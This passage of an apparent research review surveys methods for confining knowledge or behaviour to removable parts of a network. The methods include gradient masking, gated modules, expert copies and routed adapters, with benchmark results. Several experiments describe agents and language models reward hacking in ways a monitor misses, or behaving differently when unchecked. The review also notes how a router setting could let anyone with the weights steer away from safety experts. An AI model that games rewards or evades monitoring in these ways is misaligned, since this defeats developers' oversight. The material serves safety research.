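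Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, found a similar effect without masking any gradients. In each layer of a one-billion-parameter model, every Wikipedia article activated the same 500 shared neurons and its own random set of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Although the shared neurons could learn everything, switching off an article's own neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article and preserved facts that also appeared elsewhere. The researchers explain that updates from millions of other articles keep changing the shared neurons, so an article's own neurons learn its particular facts first, leaving little error for the shared neurons to correct.

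In all of these experiments, the specialisation and the related learning develop together during pretraining, whereas the reuse hypothesis is about specialisation that exists before fine-tuning starts.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) moved the mask from activations to parameters. Blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation still lets the neuron's outgoing weights change, and it also distorts the gradients of earlier layers. The paper's method, Selective Gradient Masking, computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero.

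They tested it by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and trying to remove its knowledge of biology. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer. They sorted each article into one of three groups.

| Article | Forward pass | Reserved parameters | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network runs | Learn | Do not learn |
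| Unlabelled | Whole network runs | Learn | Learn |
| Labelled as not biology | Reserved parameters set to zero | Do not learn | Learn |

The last row trains the rest of the network to manage without the reserved part, which the researchers delete at the end.

At any given level of general knowledge, the resulting model knew less biology than a model trained without the biology articles. It also knew less biology than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. Articles on other subjects contain some biology. A filter based on article labels misses it, but absorption can partly capture it. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

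The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on 92 million tokens of biology before it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. After RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted topic, the same recovery took only 13 million tokens. It took 92 million for the model trained with the stricter filter and 85 million for the one trained with the weaker filter, so deleting the reserved part was about as durable as never training on the labelled text.

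To measure how much knowledge still reached the other parameters, the team trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. They defined leakage as

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

In one run, the other parameters learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but the larger models also trained on more text. Even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

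Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. They removed all the masks from a trained model and measured how strongly each kind of text would update each set of parameters, relative to the size of those parameters. Spanish would mostly update the reserved parameters, and English would mostly update the ordinary ones. But the two languages would update the ordinary parameters by fairly similar amounts, which seems inconsistent with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of an update may matter more than its size.

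### Modules without a router

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) puts the reserved parameters in separate modules. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds several small MLPs beside the main one in each layer. During training, the label on the text determines which module runs and learns, whereas a mixture of experts uses a learned router. After training, the developer chooses which modules to leave on.

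The main MLP always runs. On text from a special domain, training always updates that domain's module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time. In the main experiment, it updated them half the time, which gives up some separation for better performance.

The performance score is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 0.6 means it needed 60%. The table shows results from a test on children's stories with four removable topics.

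| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters added later | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The model still scores fairly high on removed topics because most of what helps predict a children's story is common to all topics. GRAM nearly matches filtering, which is the important comparison. Filtering requires training a separate model for each combination of topics, whereas GRAM requires only one.

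On realistic data about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the models' knowledge of the removed subjects fell further behind an ordinary model's. However, Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each type at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and one of GRAM's results at the largest size did not fit the trend.

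With complete labels, developers could add the place later. LoRA adapters, which the team added after training the shared model on general text alone, did about as well as GRAM on the realistic data. When the team labelled only half of the text, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed domains, where lower is better, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85. The shared model had already learned from the unlabelled text before the team added the adapters. Reserving a place early therefore helps most when a developer can't label everything. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

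### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Most developers start from a model that has already finished pretraining. For MoE models, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposed REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into new experts that a developer can later remove.

REX copies eight experts in each layer, choosing those that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Marbut and colleagues used the same kind of difference to look for safety experts. REX then weakens the originals and trains the model further. Hazardous text updates only the copies, ordinary text updates only the old experts, and two extra penalties train the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. After removing the copies, the team uses a light round of RMU to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge.

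The table shows Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's results on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%, and on a test of general knowledge. "Further training" means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data without life-science material.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| REX, new experts present | 80.8% | 80.1% |
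| REX, new experts removed | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| New experts removed, no RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Best rival method (RMU) | 44.1% | 82.4% |
| RMU, after further training | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| REX, further training first, then experts removed | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| REX, experts removed first, then further training | 63.0% | 79.4% |

Removing the new experts lowered the biology score by 48.4 points. It also lowered the general knowledge score by 2.9 points, leaving it 5.2 points below the original model's. In a second MoE model, removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed the biology score, so the choice of experts matters.

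But much of the knowledge had not moved into the new experts. Without the RMU step, the model still scored 62.9% after the new experts were removed. Suppressing knowledge in the remaining parameters therefore accounted for more than half of the total drop from 83.2% to 32.4%.

In the main comparison, further training raised the score from 32.4% to 42.8% for REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% for RMU. The 42.8% applies to a developer who trains the complete model and removes the experts just before release. Someone who downloads the reduced model doesn't have those experts, and training that model further raised the score to 63.0%. This is still well below the 78.3% for RMU, but it is more relevant for models with downloadable weights.

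The difference between 42.8% and 63.0% is also relevant to the reuse hypothesis. Both runs used the same data and the same starting weights, apart from the new experts, and neither masked any gradients. Much less biology knowledge returned to the rest of the network when the specialised experts were present. This is what we would expect from absorption, and it happened in a large model during ordinary fine-tuning. However, the model had already learned this knowledge, and researchers had built the specialised experts on purpose.

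### Placing knowledge and placing values

All of these methods put knowledge in one place so that a developer can remove it. A value, by contrast, has to stay in the model and act on every topic. A virology module can remain off while the model writes a recipe or a sonnet, but an honesty module would have to stay on for both.

A developer would also have to label conduct instead of topics, which is harder to do reliably across a pretraining collection. Vocabulary and source usually identify a virology text, but honesty can appear in text on any subject, and an honest answer may use nearly the same words as a dishonest one.

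Absorption could also make refusal easy to remove. With hazardous knowledge, a developer wants the reserved part to learn so well that the rest of the network doesn't need to. If refusal were absorbed in the same way, deleting one module would remove nearly all of it. Selective Gradient Masking also trains the rest of the network to perform well with the reserved part set to zero, which for refusal would produce a model that works well without refusing. To keep refusal from being easy to remove, a developer would have to skip that step and perhaps train the rest of the network to depend on the module, but none of these experiments tried that.

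### Routing bad behaviour instead

A developer could avoid some of these problems by reserving a place in the model for the *unwanted* behaviour and then deleting that place. The original gradient-routing paper tried this with reinforcement learning. An agent moved around a 25-square grid that contained a diamond it was supposed to reach and a ghost it was supposed to avoid. The reward distinguished between the two only in some episodes, and the agent could see whether anyone was checking.

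Ordinary training taught the agent to avoid the ghost when someone was checking and to go to a nearby ghost when no one was. Cloud and colleagues instead gave the network two experts, one for the diamond and one for the ghost. In checked episodes, only the expert for the square the agent had reached could learn. In all other episodes, the whole network learned as usual. After training, they kept only the diamond expert, and the agent did reasonably well even when just 1% of episodes had been checked. With 5% checked, it did as well as the other methods did with six times as many checks. The network was very small, and the method works only if the network can still act sensibly without the deleted expert.

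*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. The researchers studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend, in settings where a monitor detects only some of the cheating. In one toy task, the model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for adding a word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed", so when the researchers penalised the words it detected, the model learned to say "indeed" all the time.

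Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters, one removable and one permanent, to each MLP of a frozen pretrained model. When the monitor flags an answer, only the removable adapter learns from it, at double strength. Both adapters learn from all other answers. The researchers also train the model with only the permanent adapter switched on. The standard method does this step on separate tasks that offer no chance to cheat, but in the toy experiments they reused the same tasks and penalised the cheating that the monitor caught. They also had to change the optimiser, because Adam's rescaling would have cancelled much of the difference in strength between the two adapters' updates.

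The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles that allowed several kinds of cheating, only one of which the monitor could detect. With a penalty, the model stopped using that kind and cheated in another way in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, it used the detectable kind in up to 38% of its answers during training. After the researchers deleted the removable adapter, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Training the same two adapters without routing left cheating at about 22%.

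Absorption may not explain this success. Once a model earns its reward by cheating in one way, training puts little pressure on it to learn others, so there may have been no unlabelled cheating to absorb. Ward and colleagues say their evidence for absorption is weak. In exploratory tests on the toy tasks, the gradients did not show the strong separation between adapters that Shilov and colleagues had found for Spanish and English.

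A supervised experiment with Qwen3-32B avoids the first problem because the training answers were fixed in advance. Half of the answers involved cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 coding tasks, the trained model never did, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest answers both cheated about 30% of the time. But if the method had only deleted what training added, the model should have returned to about 30%. The permanent adapter must therefore have learned something that works against cheating, perhaps to counterbalance the removable one, so confining cheating to one place does not fully explain the result. The result also comes from a single training run, and without the instruction to cheat, the model cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks under most methods.

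A related method trains the removable adapter first. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on an undesired trait, froze it, and kept it attached while they trained a second adapter on data with both desired and undesired traits. They then discarded the first adapter. Because the first adapter already supplies the undesired trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Versions of the method that retained more of the desired traits generally suppressed the undesired ones less and left more hidden triggers that could bring them out.

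### A place for refusal, added late

The existing work that comes closest to giving a value a permanent place adds that place after pretraining. *UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used probes to find the layers of a chat model that best distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The researchers copied the MLP in each of those layers several times, kept the original for general use, and trained the copies as safety experts on 1,000 harmful requests. They then froze all the experts and trained a router to send harmful requests to the safety experts and harmless ones to the original.

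In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of responses to disguised harmful requests that did not get the worst harm rating rose from 65% to 91%, compared with 78% after ordinary SFT on the same data. General ability hardly changed. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 40% to 72%, but the model's score on a test for needless refusal worsened from 96 to 82, about as much as after ordinary SFT.

This gives refusal a known place, but a request that the router misclassifies as harmless can bypass the safety experts. Sun and colleagues also added a setting that shifts the router towards either the safety experts or the original MLP. Developers can adjust it easily, but anyone with the weights could use it to shift the router away from the safety experts. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) describes another late addition, which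 keeps safety training in a small side network or in copies of a trained model's final layers.

Researchers who introduce safety during pretraining have so far chosen the training text but not where in the network the safe behaviour is stored. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts short reflections on safety into the training text at regular intervals. Tice and colleagues point out that training on their documents about well-behaved AI requires no new algorithm or architecture. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses the term "native safety" for safe behaviour that a model acquires in pretraining and keeps through later fine-tuning. A reserved place for a value would need the same durability, but the definition doesn't require the behaviour to have a particular location.

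None of these projects reserves a place for a value in a large model before or during pretraining. GRAM could be a starting point if one of its modules always ran and learned from text in which people tell awkward truths or refuse to cause harm. If absorption occurs, what the model learns in later safety fine-tuning should also end up in that module. But GRAM has been tested only on pretrained models, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.
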